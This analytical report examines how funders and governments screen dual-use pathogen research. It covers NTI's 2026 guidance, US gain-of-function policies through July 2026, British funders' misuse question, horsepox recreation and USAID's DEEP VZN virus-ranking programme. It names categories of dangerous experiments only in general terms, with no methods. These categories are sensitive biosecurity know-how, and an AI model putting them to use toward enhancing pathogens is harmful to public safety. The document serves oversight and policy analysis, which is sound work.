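| **The knowledge** | Could someone repurpose the findings or methods to cause harm deliberately? | Magnitude |
| **The procedures** | Do the methods, quantities or animals involved make an accident more likely? | Probability |
| **The people and the laboratory** | How good are the containment, the safety staff and the institution's record? | Probability |
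| **Safer alternatives** | Could safer research give similar information? Could the same money produce the same health benefits in another way? | Whether the benefits justify the risk |
| **Fairness** | Will the people exposed to the risk share in the benefits? | Whether the benefits justify the risk |

The questions about probability are mostly useful for judging accidents. An institution's biosecurity record helps reviewers judge the risk of theft, but none of the questions covers how likely anyone is to misuse published findings. The one question about repurposing knowledge does not help much either, because the correct answer for research on dangerous pathogens is nearly always yes. A funder that wants to distinguish a minor information hazard from a serious one will have to add Lewis and colleagues' questions about what a finding adds to public knowledge and who could use it.

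NTI does not assign scores or say how many worrying answers should lead to a refusal. This is reasonable, since nobody has reliable probabilities for such events and a score would look more precise than it was. But two funders could give the same answers about a proposal and still decide differently, which gives a refused applicant a reason to try elsewhere.

The questions about alternatives are the most original part of the guidance. A funder first asks whether a safer experiment could provide the same or sufficiently similar information, then whether funding different science could achieve the same health benefits, even if it produced different information. NTI's example is that vaccine or drug development might do as much good as a risky study without adding to pandemic risk. The same reasoning could lead a funder to threat-agnostic work such as better masks. But a programme officer with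 a virology-only budget cannot fund masks, so someone more senior has to ask this second question.

Questions about a laboratory's record favour institutions that already have one, many of them in rich countries. NTI offsets this by suggesting that funders help pay for better safety where it falls short. This help costs money, so a small foundation may find it easier to choose an applicant who does not need it. CEPI's *Biosecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* (2025) includes a trial of an international laboratory standard at up to ten CEPI-sponsored institutions. CEPI also says its policy should not unduly impede diverse participation in its research.

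### Safeguards, publication and the duty to pause

If the funder still favours the project, it checks that the laboratory meets recognised standards, that a qualified biosafety officer has approved the facilities and the proposal, and that the safety work has staff and money. NTI provides a checklist of nine areas of biosecurity, including staff vetting, control of materials and emergency response. When an applicant falls short, the funder can offer advice or money, or in some cases decline the proposal. If nobody can reduce a critical risk, the work should not proceed.

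The grantee also needs a pre-publication plan that identifies which data are sensitive, sets out who approves their release and includes measures against information hazards. If the grantee has no plan, the funder helps to write one. Writing the plan before there are any results should prevent some late disputes over secrecy. The funder and grantee may still disagree about a particular paper, so the grant agreement should give one of them the final decision.

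Researchers must also have a plan to pause work and notify the funder if they make an unexpected finding with serious consequences, such as a safety risk, a dual-use application, or an effect on public health or national security. NTI is firmer about this than about publication, and tells funders to require a plan before the project proceeds. It does not specify who decides when work can restart. A funder without scientific staff would need to find an independent adviser in advance, because otherwise only the team that made the discovery could judge it.

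This duty applies only to projects that the rapid screen has flagged, but a project that looks harmless can still produce unexpected, alarming results. The Australian mousepox project would probably have passed the rapid screen because the virus does not infect people, so its funder would have had no reason under the guidance to ask for a pause plan. Funders could easily close this gap by putting a duty to pause and notify in every biological research grant.

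The order of the steps is also awkward. In 2018 Wellcome and NTI proposed weighing a project's benefits against the risk that remained after mitigation. Under the 2026 guidance, funders weigh risks and benefits before they examine most of the safeguards. One core requirement is that applicants have already minimised the remaining risk, but a funder can hardly judge that without seeing their plans, and will probably have to return to the detailed assessment once it has them.

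### An invented proposal

Suppose a university team asks a foundation for $3 million to study a newly discovered animal virus with no known human infections. The team wants to test local people for past infection, study the natural virus, create a version that infects people more easily, and start work on a vaccine. It would use the modified virus to learn which natural changes should cause alarm.

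The scientific reviewers like the proposal and consider the modified virus its most original part. In the rapid screen, the programme officer sees that the project involves laboratory work. The project then meets two of the triggers, because nobody knows how widely the virus could spread and because the team plans to make it more dangerous. The foundation asks for more information and assesses each part of the proposal separately.

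| Part of the project | What the foundation finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing local people for past infection** | Low risk, but nobody has consulted the residents | Fund after consultation |
| **Studying the natural virus** | Useful, but the laboratory has only a part-time safety officer | Change: pay for a full-time officer, who must approve the laboratory before work starts |
| **Creating a more infectious version** | An accident could be far worse, the findings could help an attacker, and a safer study might provide similar information | Refuse |
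| **Starting work on a vaccine** | A plausible health benefit, but no plan for who would receive the vaccine | Fund once the team has a plan for fair access |

The refusal is the hardest decision. The foundation suggests comparing natural virus samples whose behaviour scientists already understand. The team replies that natural samples can reveal only changes that have already happened, while it wants advance warning of the next one. This objection is fair, since the safer study would miss some of that information. The foundation still refuses, because the team cannot show that health authorities would use the warning in the near term, and because the foundation thinks the safer study would reveal enough. A foundation that cared more about forecasting might apply the same guidance and fund this part.

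To meet the foundation's conditions, the team then writes a pre-publication plan and agrees to pause if it finds something alarming. In the second year it discovers that the natural virus infects people more easily than anyone expected, so it stops and calls the foundation. Health officials urgently need to know, but the details might also interest an attacker. The pause gives the foundation and the team time to warn the officials privately before deciding what to publish.

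### Judging scientific merit first

NTI tells funders to apply the guidance only to shortlisted proposals that have already shown significant scientific value. This saves work, since a funder doesn't have to assess the dangers of a project it would reject anyway. It also prevents reviewers from using a vague security concern as an excuse to reject science they dislike.

The disadvantage is that several scientific reviewers will have read a hazardous idea, and may have become attached to it, before anyone asks whether it should circulate. In the invented proposal, the officer who wants to refuse the modified virus has to argue against a panel that has just praised it. The rapid screen takes only minutes, so a funder could do it before sending proposals to reviewers and leave the detailed assessment until after the shortlist. NTI seems to recommend something like this on its blog, where it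 tells funders to start with "the Rapid Screening for all proposals".

NTI also suggests that funders use the detailed questions to shape their calls for proposals. Applicants would then know what to expect, and the funder would have better information. But the written answers could become a list of ways to misuse the research, and NTI's checklist covers the grantee's information security but not the security of the funder's own files.

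### Work on computers and AI-enabled design

The first screening question excludes entirely computer-based proposals from the rest of the screening. Such work cannot release a pathogen by accident, but it can produce information that helps someone make one. The examples attached to the Compact suggest that signatories review computer-based proposals whose designs could be harmful if someone made them in a laboratory, but NTI has not yet given signatories instructions for doing so.

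NTI mentions computer analysis as a possible safer alternative to a dangerous experiment. Such analysis is safer with respect to accidents, but its effect on information hazards depends on what it reveals. A funder could persuade an applicant to replace an experiment with a computer study and then have no NTI guidance for reviewing that study.

The guidance also excludes any proposal that uses AI to design, synthesise or optimise something biological, if the work could lead to a physical product such as an engineered organism. This applies even when most of the project happens in a laboratory. If the team in the invented example had used AI to design its vaccine, the guidance would not have covered its proposal. CEPI, one of the signatories, invests in AI for vaccine design, so the exclusion affects a central part of its work.

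NTI described a separate framework for these proposals as "forthcoming" in January 2026. Its project page did not list one in August, and there is no public sign that it has appeared since. NTI did publish a related paper the same month, Carter's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which proposes risk levels for different tools and ways to verify that users are legitimate. The paper includes recommendations for funders, but it mainly concerns who should have access to a tool, so it does not replace a procedure for deciding whether to fund a project.

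CEPI has written a partial substitute to use for its own grants. In CEPI's *AI tool risk identification* (2026), applicants who want to develop an AI tool rate how much it would help a skilled person cause harm, and separately how much it would lower the barrier for someone without expertise. NTI's guidance doesn't make this distinction, which matters because a tool that adds little to an expert's abilities might add a great deal to a beginner's. Applicants also rate the tool's autonomy and its benefits relative to its risks, describe their safeguards, and justify any plan to release the tool publicly.

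CEPI can then request more information, reject the proposal, refer it for further internal evaluation, agree in principle with extra oversight, or accept it. It may also require an outside evaluation or restrict who can use the tool. But applicants score themselves, and no score leads to a particular outcome. Applicants also rate the likelihood of harm twice, first from 1 to 4 and then from 1 to 5 in a final table, with no instructions for converting between the two scales.

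CEPI's AI template is for projects that develop AI tools, so a team that used someone else's tool to design a new organism might not have to complete it, even though NTI excluded this kind of project. The template is dated 2 February, but in April 2026 CEPI still listed it as in development, so it is unclear whether applicants were using it by then.

### How another state would interpret the project

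NTI's questions cover misuse in some detail, but none is about how another government would interpret the research. The closest one, on whether the work could increase an agent's potential as a weapon, concerns what someone could do with the agent. NTI also suggests consulting people whom the research might affect, such as residents near a field site and public health authorities. A funder could read this to include a foreign government, but the guidance gives it no particular reason to.

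The omission could lead a funder to make a project look more threatening. Suppose the university in the invented example could not improve its laboratory, and a defence ministry offered the use of one with excellent containment and experienced safety staff. The answers about procedures, people and facilities would improve, so a reviewer following the guidance would favour the move. A neighbouring country would see a military laboratory working on a newly discovered virus. The move would reduce the risk of an accident, but it would also reduce what Jervis calls offence-defence distinguishability.

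NTI may have left this out for practical reasons. A programme officer at a health foundation can check a laboratory's safety record but has little idea what a foreign defence ministry thinks. Still, the officer could ask who runs the laboratory, who else is paying and whether foreign scientists can visit. The officer could use the answers to identify projects that need advice from someone who knows the region, though not to predict a rival's reaction.

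Both NTI and CEPI address foreign suspicion in other parts of their work. The newsletter *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (2025) describes an NTI report on making biological research more transparent to strengthen the norm against biological weapons. CEPI plans to show arms control officials how rapid vaccine development supports the treaty banning those weapons. This may reassure other governments about vaccine research in general, but a funder would still have to consider how they might interpret a particular grant.

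### Evidence of use

No public evidence shows that any signatory has used the January 2026 guidance to refuse, change or approve a proposal. CEPI has published the most about its reviews. It planned to release a biosecurity policy in the third quarter of 2025 and released it in early 2026. Shallcross and Hebbeler, in *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight*, present the policy as support for the Compact. They describe nine sets of expectations for grantees, starting with new grantees, but do not mention NTI's guidance. CEPI was developing its policy before NTI published the guidance, and Hebbeler worked on both, so similarities between the two documents would not show that CEPI had adopted NTI's steps.

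In its self-assessment form, CEPI (2026) asks the people it funds for evidence such as completed risk assessments and emergency plans. It also asks for a full description of any work that might produce a virus with enhanced epidemic or pandemic potential. CEPI needs this description to assess the risk, but collecting it by a more secure route, along the lines that Bakerlee and Alexanian suggest, would be safer.

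Neither Sentinel Bio nor the Global Health Security Fund appears to have published how it reviews proposals under the Compact. The guidance was less than a year old in October 2026, and grant decisions are slow, so the lack of published accounts does not mean that nobody uses it. Funders also have good reasons to keep refusals private. They can discuss them privately at the Bio Funders Forum, where other funders could learn from them.

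## Public funders' rules since the 2011 bird flu experiments

NTI's guidance is voluntary, but a government can make safety review a condition of public funding. The United States has tried several ways of doing this since 2011, when two research teams submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. H5N1 has killed many of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily between people. Both teams reported that modified viruses could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a model for humans.

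The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had paid for both bird flu projects. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one team, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the other. The government did not seriously examine whether anyone could misuse the findings until the papers were ready to publish. By then the viruses existed, and editors and peer reviewers had read how the teams made them.

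### The advisory board's two recommendations

The government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts on dual-use research. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish only redacted versions. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* gives two reasons, the risk of bioterrorism and the risk of an accidental release of the viruses. Publication could increase the second risk even if no terrorist read the papers. The board feared that the details would prompt more laboratories to work on the viruses, according to Butler and Ledford's *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies* (2012). The advice was not binding, but NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back.

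On 30 March 2012 the board reversed its advice. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further scientific clarifications. According to NIH (2012), the board had considered new information in the manuscripts, the views of influenza experts, unpublished epidemiological data and security information. It concluded that the findings were directly useful for monitoring influenza because health officials could look for similar changes in natural viruses. Kawaoka told Scientific American that he thought the board now understood the public health implications better (*Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*). The World Health Organization had already advised full publication of both papers.

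Michael Osterholm, one of the six board members who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter that the meeting's agenda was not designed for a balanced reconsideration. He also warned that the board had only postponed another confrontation with Fouchier. David Relman, another of the six, told CTV News that the letter raised legitimate issues. Some experts also doubted that surveillance was thorough or fast enough to catch an evolving virus in time to act. If they were right, publication offered much less benefit than the board's majority believed, for the same risk.

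A funder reading the original proposals would have faced the same disagreement about benefits, but it could have asked for a safer experiment, settled in advance what the team would publish, or refused to fund the work. By the time the board saw the papers, even redacting them would have required someone to decide which laboratories should receive the missing details. The day before the board's reversal, the government issued a policy requiring its agencies to look for dual-use concerns in the research they funded.

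### From seven experiments to fifteen agents

That 2012 policy drew on an older list. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in the Age of Terrorism*, often called the Fink report. It identified seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone carried them out, namely those that would:

1. make a vaccine ineffective;
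2. make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs;
3. make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe dangerous;
4. make a pathogen spread more easily;
5. change which species a pathogen can infect;
6. help a pathogen escape detection;
7. help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee's list was advisory. It describes what an experiment might achieve rather than naming particular germs, so a reviewer can apply it to a virus that was unknown in 2004. The Australian mousepox result, published in 2001, fits the first item.

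The government narrowed this approach in 2012 with a policy that applied similar categories, but only to research on 15 listed agents and toxins. A short list is easy to check, and programme officers will usually agree on what it covers, but it misses anything new. Wellcome Trust and NTI criticised the combination of seven experiment types and specific agents for this reason, saying it was not comprehensive or future-proof.

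If a project met both tests and raised a serious dual-use concern, the agency had to work with the researchers on a plan to reduce the risk. The plan could change the experiment or how the team planned to communicate the results. If that was not enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or withhold funding. A companion policy in 2014 made research institutions responsible for identifying such work themselves. H5N1 was on the list, so the policy would have covered the projects that had caused the dispute.

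The main American rules have differed in what they cover and how much power they give the funder.

| Rule | What triggers review | Who decides | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2004 National Academies list** | Any of seven kinds of experiment | Scientists and their institutions, voluntarily | Advice |
| **2012 dual-use policy** | Similar kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents | The funding agency, with institutions playing a larger part after 2014 | Changes, limits on communication or refusal |
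| **2014 funding pause** | Work expected to make certain respiratory viruses more dangerous | The federal government, for the whole category | No new federal money |
| **2017 P3CO framework** | Work likely to involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | The funding agency, after advice from a departmental group | Approval, conditions or refusal |
| **2024 policy** | A wider range of agents and experiments | The institution and the agency, with departmental review for the riskiest work | Conditions, refusal or a ban in certain countries |
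| **2026 policy** | Any agent, if the work could have one of seven outcomes and serious consequences | The institution, a single outside panel and the agency | A ban on the most dangerous work; approval after review for some of the rest |

### The pause and the P3CO framework

The 2012 policy allowed the government to keep funding work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for certain "gain-of-function" studies. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability and is often harmless. The pause applied to work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The government also asked researchers with existing grants to stop such work voluntarily.

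A funding pause treats every project in a category alike, but it gives officials time to write better rules. This one lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted a framework for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight" (P3CO).

Under P3CO, an agency such as NIH had to refer to HHS any proposal "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". GAO's *HHS Could Improve Oversight of Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2023) describes a potential pandemic pathogen as likely to be highly transmissible and virulent, and able to cause significant illness or death. A group of officials then weighed the risks and benefits and advised the agency, which made the final decision. This extra review took place before the agency funded the work, when it would have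 been most useful in the H5N1 case.

According to public accounts, only three or four proposals reached the group. They reportedly included further influenza work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier, which HHS allowed to proceed. The low number could mean that hardly anyone proposed dangerous research, or that the agencies were not referring it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could not rule out the second explanation. Its January 2023 report found that the phrase "reasonably anticipated" left room for "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations" (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*). HHS therefore could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should, because its reviewers could assess only the projects that programme officers sent them.

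GAO also found that HHS disclosed little about who sat in the review group or how it applied the framework. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the group had enough technical expertise, according to GAO's comments in The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The good reasons for keeping the details of a hazardous proposal secret do not apply to the reviewers' qualifications.

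The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* notes that Congress had asked for the GAO audit in its 2020 coronavirus relief law. GAO recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and share non-sensitive information about its reviews. It also recommended that HHS assess a legal limitation in the separate programme that controls who may possess the most dangerous agents. In an emergency, this limitation forced HHS to choose between slowing the response and letting risky research proceed without proper oversight. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, according to MeriTalk.

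Three years later, GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) again called on HHS to tell the public more about how it assesses and reduces risk. It also found that research modifying potential pandemic pathogens had improved scientists' understanding of how pathogens infect people and cause disease, but that there was no broad agreement about how much practical benefit had come directly from it. This disagreement makes it difficult to weigh risks and benefits case by case, because reviewers have no settled record of past benefits to consult.

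### A policy that lasted a day

In May 2024 the White House tried to merge the dual-use policies and P3CO into one system. The new policy covered more agents and experiments and sorted them into two categories, with the more dangerous pandemic pathogens in the second. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) describes a ban on federal funding for research in either category in seven countries of concern, including China, Russia and Iran.

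Universities had a year to prepare before the policy took effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told the White House science office to revise or replace the policy. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety practitioners interpreted the policy, write that the government introduced it and then quickly rescinded it. When rules change this often, a university that has just trained its staff to apply one set of definitions has less reason to take the next set seriously.

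The order defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work on an agent that involves "enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility", and listed outcomes similar to those in the earlier dual-use policies. NIH began enforcing the order within days. In a notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH told grantees that it would terminate support for such research by foreign entities in countries of concern or in countries without adequate oversight. It would suspend all other support for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until a new policy was in place, and researchers had to review their current projects for any that qualified.

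The order gave the science office 120 days to write the new policy. The office took more than 14 months, and the suspension continued throughout.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The science office approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July 2026. It replaces all the earlier dual-use and pandemic pathogen policies. The most important change is that the government no longer starts from a list of agents. The policy can cover any microorganism or toxin, including those that harm only animals or crops, which NTI's guidance leaves out.

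Federal agencies may not fund "dangerous gain-of-function research", defined as a project that meets two tests. First, it must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes. Five are versions of items on the 2004 list: making an agent more harmful, making immunity or vaccines less effective against it, helping it resist treatment or evade detection, helping it spread, and changing the range of hosts it can infect. The other two are making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to an agent, and recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated. Second, the project must be capable of producing "significant negative societal consequences".

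Under the second test, the consequences that count "could include an information hazard" affecting public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Researchers assessing their own proposals must consider informational risks as well as biological and physical ones. This improves on a screen based only on the agent in the laboratory. But the policy does not define "information hazard", and the term applies only if the research could also lead to one of the seven outcomes. A literature review that collected scattered warnings about a known pathogen could create a serious attention hazard without falling under the policy.

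A lesser category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could produce one of the outcomes but does not clearly meet the definition of prohibited research. Agencies may fund it only after outside review. Here "potential" means that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". The policy gives no similar definition of the "substantial risk" that makes a project illegal to fund. If experts put the chance of a dangerous outcome at 10%, one reviewer might call that substantial and refuse the project, while another might call it non-trivial and send it for review. GAO's complaint about "reasonably anticipated" could easily apply to this boundary too.

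Other parts of the policy are also unclear. It says that prohibited research should not take place "in any circumstance", but a footnote tells reviewers to weigh its possible contribution to medical countermeasures against the harm. It also says that the mitigation plan is not a way to allow potential gain-of-function research, even though agencies can fund such research if it has a plan. This most likely means that the plan should change the experiment until the danger is gone. Researchers who have to certify their answers will want the agencies to confirm this.

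*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by HHS's preparedness office (ASPR), describes the policy as a single, clear standard that replaces complex and subjective policies. The standard is single, but whether it is clearer depends on guidance that the agencies still had to write.

### Who decides, and what happens to those who get it wrong

The researcher first judges whether the work might qualify as gain-of-function research and must attest to that judgement in writing before applying. If it might, an institutional committee of at least five people with relevant expertise helps analyse the risks and benefits. The funding agency checks the attestation and can identify work that the researcher missed. A single independent panel then reviews any potential gain-of-function proposal the agency is considering, normally within 90 days, and makes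 a recommendation to the agency.

This arrangement addresses some of GAO's criticisms. The panel must include experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement, name its members, confirm they have no conflicts of interest, and publish an annual report on its recommendations. It can also audit up to 25% of the attestations in which researchers found no concern. P3CO depended on agencies to refer proposals, so randomly checking those that weren't referred is sensible. At an agency the size of NIH, though, auditing a quarter of them would probably mean reading thousands of proposals a year. Having experts carefully read a much smaller sample might find more problems.

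The policy carries severe penalties, whereas earlier policies relied more on persuasion. An institution or researcher who violates it can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Grant agreements will also make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money dishonestly.

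The threat of losing five years of funding should make researchers take the form seriously, but it applies to those who fail to recognise a danger as well as those who conceal one. A cautious university may respond by labelling much ordinary research as potentially dangerous, which would overwhelm the panel, or by discouraging its scientists from studying pathogens at all. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports warnings from infectious disease experts that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared. The government replies that it still permits countermeasures and most basic research. Its critics can reasonably answer that scientists will avoid work near an uncertain boundary when a mistake could cost them their funding.

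Researchers must keep checking for danger after the grant begins. If the work may have crossed into the prohibited category, they must stop at once and notify their institution and the agency within 24 hours. These rules cover every federally funded life-science project, including those that looked harmless at the start, so they close the gap in NTI's duty to pause.

The policy does less about publication. A mitigation plan may require researchers to agree to information controls, such as warning a journal before they submit a manuscript. Journals "could consider" stricter review but need not adopt it. Purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, is exempt unless it involves a foreign institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Designs that another laboratory could use are therefore largely unscreened, although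 the White House will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

### Foreign research and national security exceptions

The July 2026 policy also prohibits federal funding for any life-science research in a country of concern, or by listed institutions and individuals abroad. In other countries, an agency must assess any research that could pose a threat and decide whether local oversight is adequate. The ban is far broader than the gain-of-function rules because it covers harmless studies as well as dangerous ones.

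There is a case for ending joint projects with laboratories in hostile countries, because an American agency has trouble inspecting those laboratories and cannot stop their governments from using the results. But joint projects also let scientists on each side see some of what the other is doing, so ending them makes it harder for each side to tell whether the other's research is offensive or defensive.

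An exception for urgent research could make rival governments more suspicious. Agency heads may request a review within 30 days if the work is critical to national security and its potential benefits exceed the risks, or if it responds to a declared health or agricultural emergency. The panel still reviews these projects, and the ban on dangerous gain-of-function research still applies. But a rival government may notice that research important to American security can get a faster decision, and that the panel's public report will leave out sensitive details.

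None of the tests covers how another state would interpret a project. The State Department can give the panel information, so it could raise the issue. That step would be a natural place for a question about the security dilemma, which the panel could add when it writes its own procedures.

### The position in late 2026

The policy was in force by late 2026, but the system for applying it was incomplete. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, kept all previously identified potential gain-of-function projects on hold. The suspension will end once the agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review panel. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed those projects as paused.

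The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to establish the panel. One passage gives departments 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue guidance, while another requires guidance for research institutions within 120 days, by 17 November 2026. NIH's notice uses the 120-day deadline. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still listed the policy under "future" changes and included no NIH guidance for it.

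Some of the suspended projects may prove to be permissible, but their researchers had by then waited about 18 months for a procedure to determine this. The 2014 pause, which lasted more than three years, caused a similar delay. Stopping work before a replacement procedure is ready can hold up permissible research, but it also keeps the government from funding prohibited research in the meantime, provided that researchers identified their projects correctly.

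### The question on British application forms

Three British funders, the Wellcome Trust, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC) and the Medical Research Council (MRC), have relied on a much simpler screen. In 2005 they agreed to add a question to their application forms asking applicants to consider whether their proposed research carries a risk of misuse. Peer reviewers and funding committees can then raise concerns that the applicant missed.

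The question doesn't list agents, so it is at least as broad as the first part of the 2026 American test. It could prompt an applicant to mention a harmless virus with dangerous implications, a computer model or a crop disease. Asking it also takes almost no effort. But applicants have a strong incentive to answer "no", and a British applicant who does so without thinking may still get the grant. In the United States, a researcher who gives a false answer may lose five years of federal funding.

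In their 2015 statement, the three funders acknowledged that projects with potential for misuse are hard to identify. Wellcome Trust and NTI describe the approach as self-governance, with funders, researchers and research communities sharing the work. This can succeed if reviewers understand the problem and speak up. But a committee of flu specialists may include several people who do similar experiments and are likely to see more benefit in them than an outsider would.

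None of the three funders appears to have published figures on how applicants answer. Such figures would be useful even without details of the proposals. If only two of 1,000 applicants reported a risk, the funder could read a random sample of the other 998 proposals to check for risks that applicants hadn't reported. A high number of reported risks wouldn't prove that the question works either, since some applicants might report trivial risks to look conscientious. The funder would also need to know how often an answer led to closer review or a change in the project.

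### Horsepox and private money

In January 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans published a paper in *PLoS ONE* reporting that they had recreated horsepox, a virus thought to be extinct in nature. Evans's laboratory at the University of Alberta did the work with funding from a pharmaceutical company that Lederman led. The three presented the virus as a possible vaccine, but many biosecurity experts feared that the work would help someone recreate smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it.

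None of the American rules then in force would have stopped the horsepox project, because they governed federal money and the project was private and Canadian. Horsepox was not among the 15 agents in the 2012 policy, and P3CO would probably not have covered it even if NIH had been the funder, because its ability to cause a human pandemic was doubtful. The 2004 list does not mention recreating extinct viruses either. The British funders' question to applicants might have flagged the project, if one of the three funders had received the proposal and the applicants had answered with smallpox in mind.

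The researchers defended the work on two main grounds. They said a vaccine based on horsepox might be safer than older smallpox vaccines, some of which can cause serious side effects. Evans also argued that recreating a poxvirus was already possible, and that the world needed to accept this and prepare for it. He conceded that publication might have increased the risk, but thought the risk had always been there.

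The medical argument is the weaker of the two, because a safer smallpox vaccine already existed. The second argument has some force, because scientists had recreated other viruses before, and governments that wrongly believe smallpox is gone for good may neglect their vaccine stocks. But "already possible" may mean only that a few experts expect success. A published example removes the doubt, and it could also supply practical knowledge that an expert's prediction would not.

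Gregory Lewis's criticism was mainly about who made the decision. He saw a possible case of the unilateralist's curse, because other scientists who could have done the same work may have judged it too dangerous and stayed silent. His criticism could hold even if the authors were not reckless, or even mistaken about any particular fact.

The rules have since come closer to covering this case. The 2026 policy lists recreating an extinct agent among its seven outcomes, and a reviewer could count the help this might give someone seeking smallpox as an information hazard. If an American university that receives federal life-science money did the same work for a company today, it would have to identify the project and report it to its main federal funder each year. The policy strongly encourages the university to prevent such privately funded work but does not directly prohibit it. The annual report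 might also arrive after the experiment was finished.

A company with no federal funding has even fewer obligations. The government encourages it to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that not doing so may affect its eligibility for federal money later, but this matters little to a firm that never plans to apply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, earlier policies had not covered research without federal funding. The 2025 executive order asked the White House science office for a strategy on such research. The government acknowledges that stopping all of it would require legislation, and has left the question of private funding to an interagency working group.

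## DEEP VZN, a virus-discovery programme cancelled by its funder

The American rules mostly judge one research project at a time, but in 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched a whole programme, DEEP VZN, to find unknown animal viruses and work out which ones could cause a pandemic. The name is short for "Discovery & Exploration of Emerging Pathogens – Viral Zoonoses"; zoonoses are diseases that people catch from animals. Critics argued that a public list of the most dangerous viruses would be more useful for starting a pandemic than for preventing one. USAID cancelled the programme in 2023, before any fieldwork began.

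### What USAID planned

USAID's call for applications, *Discovery & Exploration of Emerging Pathogens* (2021), offered up to $125 million over five years. COVID-19 had by then killed more than three million people, and USAID argued that governments needed to know about such viruses before outbreaks began. The grantee would look for unknown viruses in wildlife, livestock and people, assess whether they could infect people and spread, and rank them by risk. It would share the data publicly so that others could develop vaccines, improve surveillance and reduce people's exposure.

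DEEP VZN followed PREDICT, a USAID programme that had found about 1,000 new viruses in a decade. According to Washington State University's *WSU to lead $125 million USAID project to detect emerging viruses*, the university and its partners planned to collect over 800,000 samples in up to 12 countries for DEEP VZN and expected to find 8,000 to 12,000 new viruses. The partners were two other universities and the health nonprofits PATH and FHI 360.

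USAID did consider the risk of accidents. In January 2021, when it expected to spend at most $35 million, it approved an environmental review of a plan that included testing whether new viruses could spread between mammals. By May it had raised the budget and ruled out those tests, along with gain-of-function research, "because of the safety risk involved". The grantee could still help a country send high-priority viruses to a more secure laboratory for the same tests. This would make an accident less likely, but the tests would produce the same information.

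Very little of the work took place. A funding record released by Washington State University (2023) shows that the university gave FHI 360 only a partial budget until USAID approved the work plan. Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled* reports that USAID had allocated about 10% of the promised money and had not yet approved fieldwork when it ended the programme.

### The argument against making the list

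Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who favours protective equipment for every essential worker, testified to a House subcommittee in December 2021, two months after the launch. In his written testimony, Esvelt (2021), in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, argued that any virus able to cause another pandemic is a weapon of mass destruction. Finding one would therefore be a problem for arms control as well as public health. With help from the summary by Said (2021), in *Pandemic virus prediction*, his argument can be set out like this:

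1. If the programme succeeded, it would identify particular viruses that could cause pandemics.
2. It would publish their genomes and its assessment of how dangerous they were.
3. Thousands of people could make such a virus once they had that information.
4. One of them might release it, and the harm could be enormous.
5. The list would do little to prevent or treat the next pandemic.
6. Funders should therefore not pay for the programme.

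The information hazard would remain even if every scientist followed the safety rules and no accident occurred, because it comes from sorting viruses by their potential to cause a pandemic. USAID cited an estimate of 1.67 million undiscovered viruses in mammals and birds, and an attacker has no practical way to search them for the few that could cause one. The programme would have done that search with public money and expert staff.

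The first premise is open to doubt, because USAID acknowledged that scientists lacked efficient, standardised ways to determine reliably which new viruses were dangerous. Esvelt's warning and much of the benefit USAID promised both depended on predicting this accurately, since a poor ranking would be less useful to attackers and vaccine developers alike.

USAID could also have shared the genomes and rankings only with vetted researchers. But it planned to choose countries partly for their willingness to share findings and samples with the world. A government might reasonably object if a foreign agency collected viruses on its territory and kept the results secret.

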